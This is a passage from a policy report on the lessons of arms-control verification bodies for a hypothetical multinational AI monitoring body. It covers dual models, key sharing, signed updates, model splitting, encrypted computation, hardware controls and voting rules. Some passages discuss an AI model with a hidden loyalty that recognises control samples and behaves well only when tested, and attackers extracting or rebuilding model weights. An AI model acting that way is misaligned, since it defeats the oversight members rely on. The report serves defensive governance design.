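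CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how its centre in Vienna processes the recordings. Programs look for signals at each station and work out which came from the same event. The centre sends members automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Human analysts then correct the lists and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces take longer, since the wind has to carry them to a station. Stations digitally sign their data so that the centre can detect tampering.

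Members receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletins. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* promises them "open, equal, timely and convenient access" and leaves the final judgement about any event to them. It also lets a state have the centre filter events by that state's own criteria, free of charge, so a state that thinks the standard filter is too lenient doesn't have to persuade the others to change it.

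A difficult case for this arrangement arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. An American official said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO confirmed two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from the data. Its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR analysed the case independently and could neither confirm nor refute a test, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

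Shared data didn't settle the dispute, but it prevented one government's reading from becoming the official one. The separate analyses were less independent than they may seem. NORSAR's head of seismology pointed out that the signal was weak and came from a single station (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). A second analyst can correct a misreading of that record but can't supply another record. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American research centre CSIS, used different evidence. It examined satellite images of the site and found no sign of a test, but this doesn't rule out a small explosion in a deep cavity.

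The network's main weakness is that each country runs the stations on its own territory. On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a Russian rocket engine test killed several nuclear workers. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the two nearest Russian stations for radioactive particles stopped transmitting two days later, just before any particles were likely to reach them. Two more stations later stopped too. Russian officials blamed communication problems, and the Kremlin said that there was no cause for alarm (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). Anne Pellegrino, an outside expert, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording while Russia withheld the results.

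A digital signature exposes altered data, but it can't force a host to send any. Still, every member could see which stations had stopped sending data and when, and the CTBTO's head published a simulation of where the particles would have travelled. Withholding data from a shared network attracts attention, but no one would have noticed if a government had left a few transcripts out of its deliveries to UNSCOM.

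Equal access to data also doesn't give members equal ability to analyse it. The CTBTO's network connects more than 100 national data centres, but 187 states have signed the treaty, and some lack the staff or equipment to analyse any of the data. The CTBTO gives them software and training, but they may still rely on an ally's analysis, which brings back some of the dependence that open data was meant to remove.

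### Separate laboratories and mutual inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handles physical evidence that cannot be copied like a computer file. Its inspectors collect soil, blood or pieces of a weapon, seal the samples and record everyone who handles them. The inspected state may keep part of each sample. The OPCW's own laboratory divides the rest and sends it to designated laboratories, which must regularly pass tests in identifying unknown chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories for any off-site analysis, and the OPCW normally chooses laboratories in different countries. Each laboratory reports separately to the OPCW.

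The OPCW also includes control samples with known contents to check whether a laboratory is making mistakes. These caused confusion after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, implying that Britain had blamed the wrong substance. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The controls worked, but a government with a leaked result could use them to cast doubt on the finding.

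Several laboratories can agree about what a sample contains and still be wrong about where it came from. After the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, the OPCW's investigators could not visit the town for safety reasons, so they relied partly on samples that others had collected. They compared these with interviews and medical evidence, but they could not track the samples from the moment of collection. The monitoring body would have the same problem with a photograph that a member submitted.

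Argentina and Brazil, though rivals, inspect each other's nuclear material through ABACC, an agency they founded in 1991. Each government declares what it holds. ABACC then sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, where they compare the records with the material, take measurements and check seals. They report to a commission with two members from each country. Neither country has to trust its neighbour's inspectors to judge their own plants, and each has its own experts on the other's programme.

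Because ABACC has only two members, however, each may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. An agreement with the IAEA reduces this danger, because the IAEA inspects alongside ABACC and reaches its own conclusions. The agreement can't remove every limit on what inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil kept panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, citing commercial secrets, and the IAEA eventually accepted a partial view of them.

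### Machine learning at the inspectorates

The CTBTO has long processed data automatically, and researchers are trying to improve this processing with machine learning. The automatic bulletin contains many false events, which analysts reject. An older NDTV report described a program called VISA that could miss 60 percent fewer events than the original system. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), from the CTBTO's 2025 conference, still dealt with how such techniques could support the organisation's core tasks. The speakers came from institutes in several countries, including an American national laboratory and Russia's Skoltech, whose Evgeny Burnaev also gave the keynote.

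Analysts are unlikely to trust a program that rejects a possible nuclear test without giving a reason. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) tries to build the analysts' reasoning into a model. When several stations detect an event, an analyst asks which other stations should have detected it. If a nearby station recorded nothing, the event may be false. The model uses the same clue, so it can give an explanation that an analyst can check. Ndzana Ndzana, in *Artificial Intelligence and the CTBT*, is more hopeful and presents AI as a way to build trust between states.

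The paper's model learns from whether each automatic event also appears in the reviewed bulletin. This is sensible because the reviewed bulletin is much more reliable, but the model will also learn any mistake that the analysts make regularly. Members who analyse the raw recordings with other methods might notice such a mistake.

The IAEA has a similar problem of volume. Its cameras at nuclear plants take huge numbers of pictures that show nothing happening, and it has worked on machine learning to find the few pictures that an inspector should see. Its publications present AI as help for inspectors and analysts, who still draw the conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because an inspector can't draw a conclusion from a picture that the program never selected. The OPCW is at an earlier stage, and in October 2024 it held a conference in Morocco on what AI could do for its work.

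### Two models for the monitoring body

The seven states could combine these safeguards. When a picture arrives, the body's computer records its hash, source and time, and immediately sends a copy to all seven. Two models from rival supplier states, say an American and a Chinese one, examine the picture on separate machines, and neither receives the other's answer. If both flag the picture, it goes to the body's analysts as usual. If only one does, a panel of analysts from several member states examines it without knowing which model flagged it. All seven governments receive the results at the same time, so none gets a two-day head start to move its missiles.

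Each state can also run its own model or ask the body to apply a stricter limit for flags, as CTBTO members can. Some of the seven states will lack the staff for this, so the body should give them working software.

The panel's workload depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 daily pictures show a launcher, and that each model misses 10 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 1,980. If their errors are independent, the models will disagree about 81 pictures a day. At five minutes a picture, reviewing them takes almost seven hours, so a panel of three would occupy three analysts full time. In return, the two models together would miss only 1 percent of the launchers.

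In practice the two models' errors will not be independent. If each model misses a share *p* of launchers and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share missed by both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The table uses the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Correlation between errors | Launcher pictures that both miss | Disagreements a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 41 |
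| 0.9 | 9.1% | 8 |

The last column is easy for a busy secretariat to misread. As the models become more alike, the second model adds less, but the two also disagree less and the panel has less work, so the system appears to be improving. At a correlation of 0.9, the two together miss almost as many launchers as either would alone.

The body can measure this by using control samples, as the OPCW does. If it adds 20 pictures of known launchers to the queue each day, it will have 600 results after a month. If the models' errors are independent, both should miss the same picture about 6 times, compared with about 33 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The controls have to look like ordinary pictures, or a model with a secret loyalty might recognise them and behave well. They should also include launchers from each member, since the models may share a blind spot for only one country's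 launchers.

Parallel models are most useful against a state that has tampered with one of them. If the United States has made the American model ignore a launcher, the Chinese model will probably still flag it, and the panel will see the picture. The two models offer much less protection against a state that tampers with the picture itself. A camouflage pattern that fools one image model often fools another trained on similar data. If a satellite company withholds the picture, as Planet Labs did over Iran, neither model will have anything to analyse.

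The body therefore needs pictures from companies in more than one country and a record, open to all its members, of every picture it ordered but didn't receive. A gap over one state's missile base would then be as visible as the silent Russian stations were. If the gap persists, members could request a radar image from another supplier or send an inspector, and the council should treat the missing pictures as unresolved, never as a sign that the site is empty.

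### The price in confidentiality

Sharing raw data works fairly well for satellite pictures, because anyone with enough money can buy many of them. The body would need a licence that lets it share them with seven governments. The drawback is that each state will receive detailed pictures of its neighbours' bases, already sorted and marked. The CTBTO shares everything with its members, but under its contracts with outside researchers, at most three named people may request data for a study, and they may not pass it on or publish it in raw form (CTBTO).

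The list of places the body intends to photograph is more sensitive than the pictures, because a state that reads it in advance can hide its launchers. The body could keep the list secret until it releases the pictures, when it is too late to hide the launchers.

Tips from members need different treatment, since sharing a report from inside a missile base could get its source killed. The body could use a secret tip to decide where to point a satellite but forbid the council to use it as evidence of a violation. The accused state could then examine all the evidence against it, which Iran could not do in 2008. The body would fail to prove some real violations this way, because an informant may be the only source on a launcher in a tunnel. It should also record which state sent each tip, so that the other members can see if one member's tips are always about the same neighbour.

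A court can't share witness statements in this way. Its judges would have to rely on a small group of vetted analysts or on an information barrier, and most members would then have to trust the people with access.

### When both models learned the same thing

Models from suppliers in rival states may still make the same mistakes. The two companies may have trained on the same public satellite archives, started from the same open-weight model, or used another company's model to label their pictures. The monitoring body should ask about all of these before it buys, and then measure the shared errors itself, because a company may not know the full history of its data.

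The body can also make the models more alike by accident if it tries to improve both by training them further on the same pictures marked by its analysts. If those analysts regularly mistake a covered launcher for a fuel lorry, both models will learn to do the same, and no disagreement will reach the panel. The body could instead train each model on a different half of the marked pictures, with different analysts responsible for each half. Each model would then have less to learn from and would probably miss a few more launchers on its own, but that may be worth accepting if there are fewer that both miss.

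## Dividing technical control among several states

Using two models from rival supplier states helps the monitoring body's members notice tampering, but only after it has happened. To prevent it, the seven states can set up the system so that none of them can run, change or unlock it alone. They might divide the key that decrypts the model's weights, require several signatures on every update, or each hold a different part of the model. A group can also use cryptography to compute with a model that none of its members can see.

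Most of these methods share a weakness. A computer normally needs the complete, decrypted weights in its working memory to run a model, and anyone who copies them from there can use them without asking the other states again.

### Sharing a key among seven custodians

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The monitoring body could encrypt its model weights and give a share of the key to one custodian from each state, so that any four custodians could decrypt them.

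The method uses the fact that four points determine a cubic curve, just as two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42. (A real key might have 77 digits.) The body picks three random numbers, here 10, 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x² + 2x³

It divides every result by 97, a prime number larger than the key, and keeps only the remainder. The key is f(0), and each custodian receives the value of f at their own number.

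| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 57 | 90 | 56 | 64 | 29 | 60 | 72 |

Custodians 1 to 4 recover the key by calculating 4f(1) − 6f(2) + 4f(3) − f(4). This gives 228 − 540 + 224 − 64 = −152, and adding 97 twice gives the key, 42. Other groups of four use different multipliers but get the same key.

If only custodians 1 to 3 combine their shares, the calculation reduces to 9 − f(4). The missing share, f(4), could be any number from 0 to 96, and each would give a different key. All 97 keys are still equally likely, so even unlimited computing power would not help them find the right one.

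Secret sharing takes almost no computing time and doesn't slow the model. It protects the stored weights, so someone who steals the disk can't use them. But the computer that creates the shares and the one that later combines them each briefly hold the whole key. In newer schemes, each custodian uses their share to compute a partial decryption or signature, and a computer combines these without ever assembling the key. Even then, if the custodians decrypt the weights to run the model, the complete weights are in memory.

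An encrypted system is also slower to restart. If the power fails at night, the monitoring body's model stays off until four custodians respond.

### Independence matters more than number

Suppose each of the seven custodians has a 10 percent chance of obeying a state that wants to capture the system, and a 10 percent chance of refusing a legitimate request. If the custodians are independent, a 4-of-7 rule protects well against both problems. There are 35 ways to choose four custodians from seven, so the chance that exactly four obey the capturing state is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³. Adding the chances for five, six and seven gives 0.27 percent. It also takes four refusals to block a legitimate request, so the chance of that is the same.

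A 6-of-7 rule reduces the risk of capture to 0.0006 percent, but two refusals are then enough to block a request, which happens 15 percent of the time.

These figures no longer hold if one state already controls three custodians. One may be its own official, another may work for a company it regulates, and a third may come from a country that depends on its aid. Under the 4-of-7 rule, the state then needs only one of the other four custodians, and its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If its three custodians refuse a request, one more refusal blocks it, which also happens 34 percent of the time.

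| Rule | Captured, all independent | Blocked, all independent | Captured if one state controls three | Blocked if those three refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% | 100% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 0.01% | 100% |

Raising the threshold makes capture less likely but lets the same state block everything. The members would be better off with three independent custodians and a 2-of-3 rule, which would give a 2.8 percent chance of capture and the same chance of a blocked request. They could also add six independent custodians to the original seven and require 7 of 13. The state that controls three would then succeed 1.3 percent of the time, still almost five times as often as a state would against seven independent custodians.

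Custodians with no ties to one another may still have a weakness in common. If all seven keep their shares on the same brand of device, and there is a 1 percent chance that its manufacturer has built in a way to read them, the risk of capture is at least 1 percent under every rule in the table. Before appointing custodians, the members should therefore ask what could make several of them fail together, such as a common employer, the same brand of device, or shares stored in the same city.

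### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, a Californian non-profit organisation, is responsible for this key, which its IANA staff manage. About four times a year, the staff meet outside witnesses in a guarded facility in either Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California, and use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

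Each site that stores the root key of the internet's domain name system has seven crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate the device that contains the key and to stay while it is active. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and recovering that key takes five of them. Nobody in either group may be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 people in these roles from 17 countries, including China, Chile and Zimbabwe, and only three are American.

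A crypto officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, but no part of the root key itself. The box contains a smart card or similar credential that helps to activate the device holding the root key. The officers also act as witnesses. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, one of the representatives describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags during a ceremony.

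The arrangement has a good record, and the problems so far have come from a safe, a pandemic and a supplier. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and April 2026. IANA (2026) reports that the latest annual audit of the root key was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions.

IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that a fault discovered on 11 February had delayed the next day's ceremony in El Segundo. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reported that a locksmith needed 20 hours to drill out the lock on a safe. The ceremony took place four days late.

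Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Several posted their deposit-box keys to California in tamper-evident bags, and ICANN's staff opened the boxes while the officers watched online. The staff also signed enough working keys for nine months instead of three. The officers had consented, but one organisation's staff now carried out every step in the room, and the next ceremony was ten months away. InfoQ (2020) had reported a less attractive option, in which staff in California would force the boxes open, possibly with a locksmith's help.

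That option existed because the rules require each site to store everything needed to activate the device. The officers' PINs would not have been an obstacle either, since the policy sets every smart card's PIN to 11223344. The metal keys therefore protect the root key much better against dishonest staff and burglars than against a government that controls the building. The United States hosts both sites, so the holders' 17 nationalities don't make the key independent of the US government. Witnesses, cameras and auditors would make it hard for that government to use the key secretly, and there is no sign that it has tried.

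*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US government consultation, shows an alternative in which several operators would each hold a share of the root key itself. This design would better protect an international institution, provided the shares stayed in different countries.

The supplier caused the longest disruption. In April 2023 ICANN learned that the manufacturer of its key-storage devices was leaving the business. They had been the only suitable devices with the highest security certification, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), and ICANN could not transfer the root key from them to another company's product. It therefore had to create a new root key on new devices and give the whole internet time to accept it. ICANN never used a key it had generated on the old devices that April.

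The new key took over on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's announcement. Four days later, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN could take this long because it had bought spare units of the old device. An institution that locks its weights into one company's hardware also needs spares, or a separate encrypted backup that it can open on other machines.

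The replacement also made the two sites less independent. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the credentials in Virginia are now identical to those in California, so the 14 officers guard two copies of one set. ICANN considered this acceptable because each officer's deposit-box key still works at only one site.

The monitoring body could not protect its model's weights just by copying these ceremonies. The root key is active for a few hours, four times a year, so officers from several countries can sit beside it, but a model that examines 2,000 pictures a day has to stay unlocked around the clock. The ceremonies are a better guide for decisions the body makes a few times a year, such as whether to install a new version of the model.

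### Updates that need several signatures

To approve a new version, each state compares the version's hash with that of the one its experts tested, then signs the version with a private key that only that state holds. The monitoring body's computer stores the seven matching public keys, which can check signatures but not create them. It installs the new version only if it finds enough valid signatures. Checking them takes a tiny fraction of a second, far less time than the political decision to sign.

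Joint signatures protect the system from steering by a supplier, an administrator or a single member, but they don't keep the weights secret. Anyone who copies the weights from the system's memory can run them on a computer that doesn't check signatures. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, and a copy elsewhere doesn't change the body's official results. The more serious danger is that an administrator replaces the program that checks the signatures, so the members also need attestation to see which program is running.

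In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine jointly signed updates for AI chips under a treaty between major powers. In their basic scheme, every approving state must sign a change to the chip's rules. Each version expires after a period such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a new one. This stops anybody from avoiding a new rule by staying on an old version.

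Expiry also lets states cut off the system. If the seven states need six signatures every three months to keep their model running, and each request has a 15 percent chance of being blocked, the chance of a shutdown within a year is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest an easier rule for extending the current version than for changing it. If an extension needs only four signatures, the monitoring body's yearly risk of a shutdown falls to about 1.1 percent. Both figures treat the quarters as independent, although a government that refuses in March will probably refuse again in June.

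The easier rule also has a loophole. Aarne and Petrie describe approvers who agree to a stricter version but secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own computers. A computer with the extension cannot detect that a newer version exists. Under the monitoring body's rules, at least three states would have to sign both documents, because one needs signatures from six of the seven states and the other needs four. The members can make this harder to hide by numbering every signature and publishing it to all seven.

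States that share control also have to decide whether each of them should have a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on one, because a majority could otherwise write rules that slow down the kind of chip one state mainly uses. In the seven-state monitoring body, four states could approve, by simple majority, a model that is bad at recognising their own launchers. Requiring six of the seven to approve each new version makes this much harder, but also blocks more updates.

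Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the chip could return to a restricted set of rules when its current version expires, but they say this would be technically very difficult for their chips. The monitoring body could get a similar effect through ordinary procedure, by letting an expired model keep sorting pictures while human analysts check every result.

### Splitting the model

The states could also divide the model itself. An AI model processes its input in layers, each of which passes its output to the next. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving different layers to different parties, so that no party could run or train the model without the others.

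Researchers tested how easily one party could rebuild the part of a model it lacked. They trained several models, replaced one section of each with random numbers, and measured how much retraining restored the original performance. They assumed that this party had all the training data. Two image-recognition models needed about 40 percent of the original training to recover fully, but much less to recover most of their performance. The size of the missing section made little difference to the amount of retraining needed, while its type and position mattered more.

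Models that had learned to play games were harder to repair, because a damaged model first had to gather useful experience again. Retraining was much easier with access to the original model's saved experience. Martic and colleagues also warned that faster ways of rebuilding a model probably exist, so an attacker might need less than 40 percent.

Dividing technical control among several states is a reasonable defence for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It gives little protection to the monitoring body's small image model, because any of the seven governments could easily afford 40 percent of the training cost, or all of it.

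Eight years later, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, dealt with an attacker who collects one piece of a split model today and another next month. Their method keeps changing the pieces so that old and new ones don't fit together. Suppose, for example, that one party multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so that together they multiply it by 30. They can switch to 12 and 2.5, and later to 3 and 10, and still multiply by 30. But an attacker who combines the old 12 with the new 10 multiplies by 120 instead. Long and colleagues do this with large random matrices and their inverses.

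If the parties change the pieces every 30 seconds, the model runs about 3 percent slower and uses about 10 percent more memory on its chips. After 10,000 changes, the language models in the experiments worked as well as before. To get a working model, an attacker with mismatched pieces needed at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train one from scratch. However, Long and colleagues tested only models with about a billion weights or fewer, and simulated all the parties on a single machine.

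Their method protects the monitoring body against a hacker who breaks into one member's computer in May and another's in June. It doesn't stop states from combining pieces they hold at the same time, because those pieces still fit together. The complete model then exists in one computer's memory, where the method no longer protects it.

Splitting also fits badly with a threshold rule. If each of the seven states holds a different piece, any one of them can stop the model. To let any four states run it but no three, the body could cut the weights into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of three states, and withhold each piece only from the states in its group. Each state would then hold 20 pieces, and any three together would lack just one. Martic and colleagues' results suggest that even one missing piece can be hard to replace, but three governments with the training data would have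 a good chance of doing so.

Splitting a model also doesn't protect its inputs or results. The state with the first layers usually sees the pictures, and the state with the last layers sees the scores first and can change them. Splitting also makes audits harder. Long and colleagues point out that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations. The monitoring body would have to audit the complete model before dividing it, and reassemble it for each repeat audit.

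### Computing with hidden numbers

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can see. Suppose three states want to add 20 and 7. The number 20 is split into three random-looking shares, 50, 31 and 36, one for each state. They add up to 117, which leaves a remainder of 20 after division by 97. The number 7 is split in the same way into 60, 11 and 33. Each state adds its two shares and takes the remainder after division by 97, which gives 13, 42 and 69. These add up to 124, which leaves a remainder of 27 after the same division. No state has seen 20 or 7, and even two of them together could not work out either number.

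Each state can do additions alone, but the states must exchange messages to multiply, and an AI model may do billions of multiplications for a single answer. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages by having one computer calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot read. The holders of the key decrypt only the result.

Secure computation can keep both the weights and the pictures hidden throughout, so a complete readable copy of the model never has to appear in memory. This is a large advantage over the other methods, though it doesn't help if the supplier that trained the model still has the original. The drawback is the extra computation. In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the overhead of each multiplication at more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. Both techniques have improved since then, but in 2026 Long and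 colleagues still described cryptographic solutions as prohibitively expensive at scale.

A small model may be an exception. If the monitoring body's model needs a tenth of a second for each picture, it finishes the daily 2,000 in 200 seconds. At 24 times the computing time this takes 80 minutes, and at 1,000 times it takes about 56 hours, so three computers could keep up. The real times would be longer, because the 2018 figures are minimums and leave out the time messages take to travel between seven capitals. Even so, the body might be able to run an image model this way long before anybody could run a large language model this way.

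The software is also getting easier to use. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents two packages that let several sites create a joint encryption key, with each site keeping its own share. The sites can then fit a statistical model to all their data without showing it to one another. The examples are regressions of the kind medical researchers use, which need very few encrypted multiplications in a row. An AI model with many layers needs far more, and it requires extra computation to stop errors from building up.

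The monitoring body could not rely on these packages in their present form. All seven parties must help to decrypt a result (a 7-of-7 rule), so under the earlier assumptions at least one would block 52 percent of requests. The packages also assume that every party follows the procedure. Narasimhan warns that a site can send a faulty contribution that corrupts the result without causing an error message. A state could therefore steer the conclusions of a system designed to prevent covert reading.

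The answers can also reveal the hidden model. Narasimhan shows that a party can work out a simple linear model from the decrypted answers if it chooses its questions carefully. Reconstructing a large AI model this way would take far more questions, but the monitoring body should still limit how many test pictures each state may submit.

### Chips that obey several states together

Three papers from 2025 propose building joint control into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small extra processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and can enforce rules on that use. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner, to a group of states, or to somebody in between.

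According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if an AI chip only has to report what it has done, its enclosure need only show signs of tampering afterwards. If the chip has to enforce rules as well, the device must also disable it permanently before an attacker can get round the rules or extract the secret keys.

Such a device could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the enclosure, and decrypt them only while the states' rules allow it. A full copy would still exist in the chip's memory, so the protection would last only while the enclosure stayed intact. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Breaking the limits on training large models would require compromising many devices.

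Most states would also have to trust hardware that another state had made. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design and manufacture a control processor for the same device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly exploit a weakness in its own processor. Smaller states could trust the device if they believed the two blocs were not working together. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

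Aarne and Petrie hope that a second processor would be cheap compared with the AI chip, and give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured the figure, because these devices don't exist yet. The design amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, which protects very well against steering but poorly against cut-off. It makes the device less reliable, since either bloc could lock it by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

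Aarne and Petrie's plan for detecting bad chips works better for a treaty than for a small institution. They propose that inspectors examine about one finished device in every thousand. If somebody has tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one. A government that wants only the monitoring body's model needs a single bad chip, which would get past the inspectors 99.9 percent of the time. Their proposal to assign finished devices to customers at random helps more. If the body buys 30 chips from a production run of 100,000, a particular bad chip has only a 0.03 percent chance of being among them.

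For now, the monitoring body would have to use ordinary chips and make it physically difficult to copy their memory. It could keep the computers in a locked cage that opens only with keys from two technicians of different nationalities, and set them to run an administrator's command only after a second administrator confirms it. The other members would still face the risk that the two technicians collude or that the host state's police cut the lock.

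## Votes, ownership and staffing in a joint AI body

Signatures and divided keys only carry out decisions that governments have already made. Even if six of the monitoring body's seven states must sign every new version of its model, each custodian will probably sign what their government tells them to. A state that controls the votes, or the people who prepare them, can therefore capture the system without breaking any cryptography.

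### Ways of counting votes

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. This protects small states, but two thirds of the members can together represent less than a tenth of the world's population, and the states that provide most of the budget are reluctant to let such a majority spend their money. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead weight votes mainly by members' financial contributions. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, uses a double majority when its members can't reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of 60 percent of members, who must together have given 60 percent of the money. Some bodies give certain members a veto, as the UN Security Council does for its five permanent members.

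The choice of rule would greatly affect the monitoring body. In this table, one state pays 40 percent of the budget and the other six pay 10 percent each.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any four states | Any four states |
| The same, with a veto for the largest funder | The largest funder and three others | The largest funder alone, or any four others |
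| More than half of the money | The largest funder and two others, or the other six together | The largest funder and one other, or any five others |
| Two thirds of the money | The largest funder and three others | The largest funder alone, or any four others |
| 85 percent of the money | The largest funder and five others | The largest funder alone, or any two others |
| Four states and more than half of the money | The largest funder and three others, or the other six together | The largest funder and one other, or any four others |

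A state's influence can differ a lot from its share of the votes. In a seven-member body where votes are proportional to funding, one state might pay four times as much as each of the others. If a decision needs more than half of the votes, the six smaller states can divide between yes and no in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the largest funder's vote decides the result in 56 of them. A smaller state's vote decides the result in only 6 of the 64 ways the other members can divide. The largest funder therefore has four times as many votes as a smaller state but decides the result about nine times as often. This calculation assumes that every division is equally likely, but real alliances make some divisions more likely than others.

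The double majority in the last row seems the best compromise for approving a new model. It prevents the largest funder from imposing a model with only two allies, and it prevents four smaller states from imposing one on the largest funder, which might stop paying if they could. Its weakness is that the largest funder needs only one ally to block an update.

### The IMF's 85 percent rule

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the votes, so the United States can be outvoted. But some of the most important decisions need 85 percent, including changes to members' quotas, which determine their contributions and most of their votes. The other 190 members together have only 83.5 percent, so they can't make such a change without the United States.

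A member can block a decision alone if its share of the votes is larger than the gap between the required majority and 100 percent. For major decisions at the IMF, that gap is 15 percent. Only the United States has a larger share, and no other member has much more than 6 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 percent, just short of a veto.

Amending the IMF's founding treaty originally took 80 percent of the votes. In the 1970s, as the US share was approaching 20 percent, the members raised the threshold to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto.

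A state whose votes are needed to pass a decision can block it by doing nothing. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled the quotas and shifted about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The US government supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. If the monitoring body adopted an 85 percent rule to reassure its smaller members, a state that paid 16 percent of the budget could delay an urgent update to the model in the same way because its parliament was busy.

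### Intelsat's American majority

The United States initially held a majority in the satellite organisation Intelsat, but later gave it up. In the early 1960s, the US government wanted a worldwide system of communications satellites, partly to gain prestige over the Soviet Union. It could have built one alone, but in August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes this history.

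Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent of the votes in total. The founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined, but the US share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1 percent, while other histories give 61 percent, which fits these rules better. If the founders keep 83 percent of their votes, a share of 61 percent falls to 50.6, but a share of 60.1 percent falls to 49.9, which is below the minimum.

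The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then win with only the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

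Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and day-to-day management may have mattered more than the votes. Comsat, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, ran the system. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. A member who objected to a technical choice presumably had to get most of the facts from Comsat.

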